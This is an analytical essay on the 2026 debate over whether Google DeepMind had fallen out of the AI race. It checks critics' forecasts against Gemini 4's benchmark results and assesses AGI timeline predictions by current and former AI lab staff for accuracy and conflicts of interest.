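Zeki's figures suggest that DeepMind gained specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound, although the firm reported a net loss of expertise in these areas. Zeki based that finding on the percentages of leavers and joiners who specialised in them, 19.2% and 15.6%, but the two groups differ in size. At two joiners per leaver, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists with every 100 leavers and gain about 31 among the 200 joiners, although the new ones might not be as good as Shazeer.

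According to Nolan, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the researchers and engineers hired in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but for only 18.6% three years later. Google told Axios that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accept. This suggests that people still want to work at Google, but the figure doesn't cover those who never apply.

The former employee's complaint about Hassabis has some support. A current DeepMind engineer told Nolan that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, but that Brin was very hands-on. Alex Turner had made a similar observation to Axios in July. Google replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office and regularly visited California. Both accounts could be accurate, since Hassabis could be in the office without visiting the engineers. The comparison with Amodei is weaker because the former employee was repeating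 what people say about Amodei.

Liu correctly reported in the post that three of Gemini's four co-leads had left; only Kavukcuoglu remained. Liu also predicted that "more talent will be leaving", which is almost certain to come true at a company of Google's size. The forecast would have been useful if Liu had said how many people would leave, or how senior they would be.

### SemiAnalysis gives Google no chance

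The harshest forecast came from outside. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and AI to investors and companies. Two days after the shake-up, its analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of having the best model again "have dropped to zero". (GCP is Google Cloud, the business that rents out computing power.)

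The former researchers argued that Google lacked conviction. OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to get as much computing power as possible because they believed that AI would soon improve itself, whereas Google was selling large amounts of its own to Anthropic on long contracts. The researchers said bureaucracy and caution made this worse, pointing out that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but Google wouldn't release it for fear of disrupting its main business.

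Kan and colleagues also acknowledge that the old leadership wasn't working, so a new team might have better odds of catching up, perhaps after Google buys a neolab, which is the best argument against their own view. They dismissed it because they blamed Google's culture rather than Dean or Shazeer, and new leaders would inherit that culture. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports a low probability of Google catching up rather than zero, because Google fell behind after ChatGPT and recovered with the same culture and some of the same leaders.

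Some of their reporting was more accurate than Google's public statements. They wrote on 7 August that Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. Three days later, Fortune published a Google spokesperson's statement that the model was in testing. People familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that Google had abandoned the model, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*.

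### Whether Google had withdrawn by choice

Commentators who agreed that Google was behind disagreed about why. In July the newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, suggested that Google had withdrawn deliberately. He wrote that Hassabis considered coding agents that automate AI research the wrong route to AGI and was steering Google towards world models, which simulate the physical world. In his view, Google could afford the risk because its other businesses would pay for it. Romero called this informed speculation and warned against dismissing Google.

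Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit* replied that the evidence suggested the opposite. Brin had told staff in a memo to "urgently bridge the gap" in agents, and Google had formed a special team to do it. Google had also moved Jumper, the Nobel laureate, onto coding before he left for Anthropic. Hassabis himself had listed agents among his research interests and called Gemini a key component of an eventual AGI system. Turing Post considered Google behind and divided, with its founders and chief executive, Sundar Pichai, controlling the budget.

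Turing Post had the better argument, because a company that had given up on agents would have had no reason to put a protein scientist on coding. Reuters then interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development, and The Business Times reported that these people tied the August reorganisation to an effort to regain the lead. Romero may still be right about what Hassabis would have preferred, but one executive's scientific preferences are a poor guide to how a company of Google's size spends its money.

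### How Gemini 4 performed

Google launched three versions of Gemini 4 that determined its position in the AI race over the following weeks. Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Position | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Selected users |
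| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | First | Selected users |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Third | Public |

Argon put Google back among the top three labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model. FutureSearch ranked the model ninth, which is compatible with Google being a top-three lab because one lab can have several models near the top of the list.

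Carbon then took first place, 82 days after Kan and colleagues had put the odds of that at zero. They can't easily object to the measure, because they had used Artificial Analysis' figures themselves to show how far Gemini had fallen. They also thought it likely that Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, would both pass Google by the end of the year. Both were ahead of Google in August, but by 18 November only OpenAI and Anthropic were.

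The scores of 53 and 59 come from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index. The company introduced version 5, with two new tests and three upgraded ones, on 27 October, the day before it published Carbon's result. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon was nine points ahead of Argon on the new version, so Argon would have scored about 50. Subtracting 53 from 59 therefore understates the improvement. The change of tests could also have affected the ranking, because another mix might have favoured a different model.

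Carbon led the index but came first on only four of its nine tests, and it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by three points on a separate index of coding agents. Most people couldn't use Carbon, and it had lost the lead by 17 November, when OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra entered the index in second place. Neon, the first of the three to be public from launch, was behind that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But it was about level with Anthropic's best models on coding agents, which Google's own engineers said the company had neglected.

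Artificial Analysis also has a tie to Google. On 10 November it announced that it had worked with DeepMind to launch a new test of office work designed by DeepMind. Nothing suggests that this affected the rankings, and Artificial Analysis had placed Google well down the list in August. Readers should still know about the link when one company's rankings are the only basis for deciding who was right.

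Around the time of Argon's debut, Google employees with direct access to the project told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on standard tests but less well when employees used it for work, especially on certain coding tasks. Two of them suspected that Google had focused too much on test scores, a practice the industry calls benchmaxxing. Another employee told Bloomberg there was "large consensus" inside Google that the model was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy coding work. Business Standard reported that Google also rejected the criticism.

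This objection applies less to Carbon's result, because most of version 5 uses private data, which makes it harder for a lab to tailor a model to the test. Even so, an engineer who finds a model frustrating may be noticing something the test doesn't measure. These doubts are a good reason not to treat Carbon's first place as proof that Google had the most useful model, but they aren't enough to defend the claim that Google could never compete again.

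### The former Google forecaster's mistake

Gemini 4 Argon reached general release on 13 October, eight months before FutureSearch's central estimate and five months before the start of its 80% range. Most industry observers had expected a launch in late 2026. FutureSearch had considered and rejected that view, so its former Google employee's forecast was less accurate than theirs.

The reasoning was careful. FutureSearch wrote that Google had begun the main stage of training in late July, that such runs take at least 100 days, and that further training and a 30-day federal review would follow. But Google launched Argon about two months after that supposed start. Either training had begun earlier than FutureSearch believed or Google had found a quicker way to train the model. A current employee might have known which, but the author had left four years earlier and had to rely on public reports.

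The June failure probably made things worse. Having expected Gemini 3.5 Pro too soon, the author concluded that delay was now normal for Google and applied that lesson to Gemini 4. FutureSearch openly graded the forecast on 16 October, but it now estimated that a Gemini model would next top the index around November 2027, and Carbon topped it 12 days after the grading.

Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome. If an event given probability *p* occurs, the penalty is (1 − *p*)². FutureSearch's range implied about a 10% chance that Gemini would lead by 20 February 2027, which gives a penalty of 0.81. SemiAnalysis' forecast of zero gives the maximum penalty of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have given 0.25. One result is weak evidence of FutureSearch's general skill, because events with a 10% chance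 should happen one time in ten, but a single occurrence is enough to show that a forecast of zero was wrong.

### What Google's chips, cash and products are worth

Much of the argument about Google in August was about two different questions: whether it would have the best model and whether it would do well as a business. People who gave opposite answers often agreed about the facts.

Google's defenders pointed to resources it would keep even if researchers left. In *Seven reasons I wouldn’t count Google out*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, listed its data, its chips, its $132 billion in profits the previous year, and products such as Search, Android and YouTube that can deliver AI to a huge audience. His case depended partly on his skepticism. He expected several labs to end up level and earn modest profits from these models, in which case Google could outlast OpenAI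 and Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well without leading on models because it also owned the chips, the cloud and the applications.

In *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, Albergotti (2026) went further, arguing that Google might never regain the lead but that this probably didn't matter. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the publisher O'Reilly Media, compared Google to George Westinghouse, whose alternating current brought electricity to far more people than Thomas Edison's more celebrated system did. In *GoogleはAI競争に負けたのか*, 一色 (2026) compared this reading with SemiAnalysis's and noted that both start from the same facts.

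SemiAnalysis agreed that the business was in excellent health, but saw a risk that management would favour its chip and computing customers over its own lab if it prioritised revenue. It estimated that more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 were being sold directly to Anthropic. Gemini was bringing in about $12 billion a year. By the end of 2027, SemiAnalysis expected over $73 billion from renting AI computing to other companies and another $120 billion from chip sales. There was some evidence for the concern, as DeepMind researchers were frustrated by their limited access to the chips, according to a CNBC report summarised by The Decoder.

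The autumn results support the defenders on this point, at least for now. Pichai had announced that Gemini 4 would be Google's largest training run, and Google evidently had enough chips for it despite selling some to Anthropic. Its cash and chips also let it recover from abandoning Gemini 3.5 Pro. One analyst estimates that a training run on that scale can cost as much as $400 million, a loss that a start-up might not have survived. Products with more than a billion users helped Google's business, but they can't explain why Carbon scored well on scientific reasoning.

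### Whether the mistakes followed the speakers' interests

The commentary did not consistently match the commentators' financial interests. If those interests had driven it, people who stood to gain from Google's decline should have been too pessimistic about the company, and people who stood to gain from its success too optimistic.

| Speaker | Interest on the public record | Claim about Google | Result by early December 2026 |
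|---|---|---|---|
| Rohan Anil | Co-founded another AI lab | It is finished | No sign of it so far |
| SemiAnalysis | Sells research on the industry | It will never have the best model again | Wrong within 12 weeks |
| FutureSearch's author | None declared | It will next lead around November 2027 | Wrong by about a year |
| 94040's writer | Owns Alphabet shares | The shake-up will help Gemini | Fits the results |
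| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Runs DeepMind | It will always be at the frontier | Fits the results, but "always" is a long time |
| Geoffrey Hinton | None found for the time of his interview | It will win | Undecided |

Anil's pessimism matched his interest as a founder, but FutureSearch's author, who had declared no stake in Google's decline, made much the same mistake in far more detail. SemiAnalysis had a reason to reach a dramatic verdict, since that attracts subscribers, but no obvious reason to prefer a pessimistic verdict to an optimistic one. In its article, it also predicted that Google Cloud would grow much faster than other analysts expected, which was fairly good news for Alphabet shareholders.

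A reader who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would have dismissed 94040 and Kavukcuoglu, whose optimism proved most accurate, and kept FutureSearch. This doesn't show that shareholders and executives are better forecasters. Kavukcuoglu spoke in late September, when he could see Gemini 4's results and the public couldn't, and he would probably have sounded confident whatever the results were.

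The pessimists reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. They could all see that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and that famous people had left, and both facts were true. "We're behind," one current employee had told Axios in July, and the rankings supported that too. Their mistake was to infer Google's position months later from its position that summer. A former employee who doesn't know how the next model is coming along has no special advantage in making that prediction. When several experts draw the same conclusion from the same headlines, readers have something closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

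Who looks right also depends on the date. The pessimists looked right on 29 September, because Google's best model was far behind its rivals', but foolish on 28 October. By 18 November Google was third, a respectable position but not the triumph Hinton had predicted. Axios had observed in July that leads in this industry tend to be short, which is a reason to doubt anyone who says that a lab is finished or has won.

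The Gemini 4 results also don't show that the departures did no harm. Dean and his colleagues left eight weeks before Argon appeared, and Shazeer less than four months before, so they may have shaped much of it. Any damage to Google from losing them is more likely to show in the models it starts designing in 2027. In August, FutureSearch expected one of the fifteen or so most senior leaders still at DeepMind to leave by February 2027, with an 80% range of none to four.

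## AGI forecasts by former lab researchers and how they have fared

An AGI forecast can go untested for decades, whereas Google's critics found out within three months whether they were right because Google kept releasing models. But surveys show whether people at AI companies expect faster progress than everyone else, and several well-known forecasts by people who used to work at AI labs included claims about 2025 and 2026 that readers can already check.

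### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, while the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. In one question, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

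Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

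Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Counting them would lower the public's 39% further, probably to between 31% and 34%. Staff were not offered that answer, though they could skip a question. The public's view was also changing. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

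Familiarity with AI explains part of the gap. Among Americans who had never used AI tools, 28% expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Comparing people in similar jobs also narrows the gap a little. On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while regular AI users in computing, engineering and science expected 40% and Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Comparing staff with these users still leaves 35 points of the 47-point gap unexplained.

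The survey's most dramatic numbers need more caution. Anthropic fed people's answers into its own economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if those answers were right. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. But when Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked a different sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4% a year up to 2030. The samples and measures differ, but Anthropic's model may well account for much of the gap between the two public figures. If so, it could be inflating the staff figure as well.

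### Surveys that separate forecasters by employer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI. Its definition was a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
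- It costs no more to run than five times what the equivalent human labour costs.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a date of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

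This standard is far stricter than one Nobel-level discovery, because a system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting. The 2050 date therefore doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's staff.

The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, METR's figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

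In 2025 the same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. On this question, the experts who expected rapid progress forecast more accurately. The quarter who expected the fastest progress had given at least 81%, for a Brier penalty of 0.04 or less, and the quarter who expected the slowest had given about 30% or less, for a penalty of at least 0.49.

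The institute also compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people at AI companies are unusually optimistic, because just 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If a randomly chosen employee of those five companies expected faster progress than a randomly chosen outsider 70% of the time, and the other 56 industry panellists thought like everyone else, the figure for the whole industry group would be about 55%. A panel this size would probably be too small to detect that difference.

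Karger and colleagues recruited industry staff more narrowly, from companies that develop or apply the most advanced models. They too found that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. But their final sample included only 27 industry professionals, and most of the analysis combined them with 25 policy specialists. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. That fee would have been little incentive for someone with millions of dollars in lab shares, so those who did take part may not be typical.

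None of these surveys separates out former lab staff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) does, but it includes only four of them. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs and nine academics, about whether AI would automate AI research. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas, and the former lab researchers were divided.

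Four interviews are too few to show that people become more sceptical once they leave. If two of four former researchers see a clear path, the true share among all former researchers could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, even if the four were a random sample. They were not a random sample, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through recommendations, partly to get a variety of views.

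### Why lab staff might expect faster progress

Lab staff may expect AI to improve quickly because they know more. Anthropic's employees have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which cites Business Insider. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs had watched progress continue for years while the arguments against it "just turned out to be false".

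TecnoAndroid objected that if better access explained the gap in forecasts, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do today. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument. But staff could have answered with released models in mind, and their main advantage may be that they have seen how quickly each internal model improves on the last. In that case, the two groups could agree about current capabilities and still make different forecasts.

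They also have a financial interest. Anthropic's staff answered the poll about three months before the company's stock market listing, and most stood to become rich from it. People tend to interpret evidence in favour of their own side even when they don't mean to mislead, as the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues showed. Academics aren't neutral either. One of Field's interviewees thought university researchers who discussed these scenarios risked losing funding, and another said they might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

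A third explanation is selection, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it. Field's interviewees said that "deep believers" often left academia for the labs. The pattern appeared before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, when nobody could have held shares in them. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and those 72 typically expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than the other respondents did.

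Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the same people before they join a lab, while they work there and after they leave. If inside knowledge drives short timelines, former staff should move back towards outsiders' views as their knowledge becomes outdated. If owning shares drives them, forecasts should change when people sell. If selection explains them, forecasts should change little when people join or leave. Nobody seems to have done such a study, and all three explanations are probably partly true.

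### How lab leaders' forecasts have moved

Forecasts by the heads of the labs are a useful baseline for those of former employees because the heads' ties to the labs are obvious. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, expected something he could reasonably call AGI in the next five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that". By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. He repeated the five-to-ten-year forecast that December, which implied 2030 to 2035. By October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported, he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2029. The latest date in his forecast had moved about six years earlier in ten months.

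Hassabis's forecast changed so much that a journalist who quoted his December estimate the following autumn would have misrepresented him badly. He was still DeepMind's chairman in October, so the change isn't evidence of how he would talk without a tie to Google.

Other leaders had been bolder. In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Dario Amodei, who worked at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction can't be called wrong for another year. A former employee who forecasts AGI in 2035 is cautious by comparison, although that is still well before the expert panel's 2050.

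### Eight forecasts by people with a lab past

The forecasts below are some of the best known by people who had worked at a frontier lab, plus one Daniel Kokotajlo wrote before he joined OpenAI. The "pull" is the direction the tie would shift the forecast if it had any effect.

| Forecaster and date | Definition used | Tie at the time | Pull | Predicted for 2025 and 2026 | Result by December 2026 |
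|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2021 | None | No lab tie | None | AI plays the game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025; AI assistants do serious work in 2026 | Diplomacy came in 2022; assistants on time |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI that codes better than the best engineers, then AI better than people at everything | Left OpenAI; ran a donor-funded non-profit | Sooner | 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | About 75% |
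| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | Dismissed by OpenAI; started an AI fund months later | Sooner | AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Broadly true, but vague |
| Julian Schrittwieser, September 2025 | None; expert-level work in many industries | Formerly DeepMind, then employed by Anthropic | Sooner | A full day's work alone by mid-2026; expert level in many industries by the end of 2026 | Depends on the success rate; true on one test |
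| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at human level | Formerly OpenAI; founder of an education start-up | Unclear | Agents remain unreliable for years | Wrong about coding |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | Formerly OpenAI; founder of Safe Superintelligence | Towards new methods | Nothing dated | Not due |
| David Silver, April 2025 | None | Employed by DeepMind | Towards learning by trial and error | Nothing dated | Can't be scored |
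| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | Had just left Google | None on record | Nothing before 2028 | Not due |

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He imagined each year in turn and ended with AI assistants doing serious economic work, a boom in AI start-ups and no jump yet in world economic growth. The forecast was remarkably good for when it was written. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at a strong human level later than it did, as Meta's Cicero reached that level in 2022. He also expected censorship and propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories, which hasn't happened to nearly the extent he described. He had no lab tie or inside knowledge when he wrote it, so its success isn't evidence that either one improves forecasts.

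Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with four co-authors a year after leaving OpenAI. In its scenario, AI that codes better than the best human engineers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best model that summer scored about 75%. When Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the 2025 predictions in early 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though most of the broader descriptions held up.

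At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 at publication and had moved to around 2030 by November 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that he and Lifland then shortened their timelines in early 2026. Later that year, their group reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its timelines had shortened slightly further.

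The group now forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In principle, this definition is easier to test than most, but only the company could run the test, and it might not publish the result.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. It also predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. That date has arrived, but it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure, since AI was already beating most graduates in some exams when he made the prediction. It seems right for written work and coding, but is much less clear for running an office or dealing with an angry customer. He projected about $500 billion of annual investment in AI by 2026, which looks cautious now that Alphabet alone plans to spend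 up to about two-fifths of that. This spending shows that investors expect returns, but it does not show that AGI is close.

Aschenbrenner's November 2026 prediction that Claude would automate 95% of Anthropic's research within a year will be easier to score. In August, Anthropic's staff were asked a similar question about the end of 2030, and their median answer was that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model by then, IT之家 reported. Some of them may expect AI to reach that level much sooner, but the median answer doesn't imply that it will happen as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted.

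Schrittwieser helped build AlphaGo's successors at DeepMind and worked for Anthropic when he wrote *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. One of the two trends he extended was METR's measure of task length, from which he predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether he was right depends on how often the model has to succeed. Schrittwieser used METR's usual headline figure, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, though with a wide margin of error. At 80% success, the Mythos preview had reached only about three hours in May. The stricter number is closer to what most readers would have understood by the prediction, because an employer would expect a worker to finish more than half of each day's assignments.

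His second trend came from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in 44 occupations. He predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons, so on that test his prediction came true a year before his deadline. The tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, which a real job usually doesn't provide.

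Karpathy made the opposite mistake. A founding member of OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away because fixing the problems with AI agents, such as their inability to remember what they had been taught, would take that long. Within four months he wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have worked since. His forecast of AGI around 2035 could still be right, because coding is only one of the economically valuable tasks in his definition. But a large change in the technology surprised him within months, even though he was very close to it and had no lab to promote.

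Sutskever told the same podcaster that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thought that progress now depended on research again. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver's paper with Richard Sutton, gave no date for AGI, so nobody can check it against a deadline.

Hinton's AGI forecast is not yet due, but an older forecast of his can be checked. In 2016, while he was working at Google, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were short of radiologists in 2021 and still are. He has since said that he was thinking only of reading scans and was wrong about the timing. In 2023 he estimated, "without much confidence", that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. He had previously expected it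 to take 30 to 50 years.

### Whether short timelines are marketing

Critics of the labs often say that short timelines are a sales pitch, and the labs do have a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. TecnoAndroid called the conflict of interest evident in Anthropic's staff survey, which the company published 34 days before its shares began trading. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the leaders' claims with an expert panel's slower forecasts and noted that Meta was spending billions of dollars on a superintelligence division.

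Defenders reply that many people who expect AGI soon have made sacrifices over their forecasts. Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Hinton gave up a senior job at Google. Neither seems to have been trying to raise OpenAI's or Google's valuation. Their sacrifices show that they believed what they said, but don't make their predicted dates any more accurate, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

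Requests for regulation are more ambiguous. They can run against a lab shareholder's interest, as Aschenbrenner's revenue projections suggested. But Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. Small companies may be ruined by rules that large ones can afford to follow. This suspicion is fair when a large lab lobbies for licences, but it makes little sense when applied to Kokotajlo, who has no lab to protect. Ng also has an interest in light regulation, because he invests in AI start-ups.

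Anonymous interviews are a better test because the speakers have no customers to impress. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and the researchers at frontier labs still mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Anthropic's staff also gave answers that a marketing department would probably not have chosen, with most expecting US unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, nearly three times the current 4.2%. Some customers may find such a powerful product attractive, but the forecast is unlikely to win over the public or Congress.

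Changes in forecasts are also hard to explain as marketing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares people who forecast a date for AGI more than once. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus, moved them later. In the first four months of 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Amodei had a company to finance in both years, while the Metaculus crowd had nothing to sell. The simplest explanation is that they were all reacting to the same news about AI, or to each other. The comparison is rough because some of the ranges are guesses and it treats different definitions of AGI as equivalent.

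Concern about very fast progress has also spread well beyond the companies that profit from it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. Writing about the possibility of an intelligence explosion doesn't commit them to a date for one, and some of the academics have company ties too. Anton Korinek, for example, listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

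The charge that AGI forecasts are marketing is therefore stronger against companies than against their current and former employees. A company decides which forecasts to publish and when, and short timelines help it raise money. Its employees mostly seem to mean what they say, but they could still be wrong, because sincere people with valuable shares can be too easily convinced. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth more than $1 trillion. The same belief has made many of its staff both frightened and rich, and they may not know whether fear or wealth affects their forecasts more.

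### Whether sceptical founders are promoting their own methods

The opposite charge is that founders who call current methods inadequate are advertising their start-ups. Sutskever's claim that AI has returned to an age of research suits his company, Safe Superintelligence, which has far less computing power than OpenAI or Google. If computing power were all that mattered, investors would have little reason to fund it. Silver's company likewise sells the approach his paper recommended.

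Silver, though, already favoured learning by trial and error when he worked at DeepMind. His belief could have come from his success with AlphaGo, and that could bias him more than his shares do. Sutskever's public doubts about scaling are harder to separate from his company, because he made his best-known remarks after founding it in June 2024. Karpathy is a partial comparison, because his start-up teaches people about AI and doesn't depend on replacing current methods. He was about as cautious as Sutskever, which makes it more plausible that an honest expert could hold Sutskever's view in late 2025, though it doesn't explain why Sutskever held it.

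The label "sceptical" is misleading when applied to forecast dates. In November 2025 Sutskever forecast 5 to 20 years, which runs from 2030 to 2045. Hinton gave the same number of years in May 2023, which runs from 2028 to 2043. The press usually presents Sutskever as a critic of scaling and Hinton as someone warning of danger, but their ranges overlap for 13 years, and Karpathy's 2035 falls inside both. All three expected something like AGI before the expert panel's median of 2050, though their definitions were looser. Reporters who quote Sutskever as a counterweight to Hinton are showing readers a disagreement about methods and consequences, but hardly any about timing.

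### What so few forecasts can show

These eight forecasts don't show whether former lab researchers are better than other people at predicting AGI. Only five made claims about 2025 or 2026 that were specific enough to try to score, and people remember the forecasts that became famous. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous largely because it turned out well. If 100 people had written such essays and each had a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about five would now be celebrated and the rest would be forgotten.

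The errors don't consistently match the forecasters' interests. Kokotajlo underestimated the pace of progress when he had no tie to a lab, then overestimated it after giving one up. Schrittwieser, the only one of the five employed by a lab at the time, did well by the measures he chose. Karpathy played down coding agents although he had no obvious interest in doing so. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about 2025 were both wrong in the direction that would have suited an AI company, but two examples chosen with hindsight are very weak evidence of a pattern.

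A fairer test would use the same dated questions for former staff, current staff and outsiders, and count every answer, including those that turn out to be badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is due to continue until 2028, comes closest. If the institute recorded when panel members joined and left the labs, it could compare the three groups directly. For the forecasts in the table, the next important date is the end of 2027, when Aschenbrenner's AGI date, the superintelligence in *AI 2027* and Amodei's prediction all come due.

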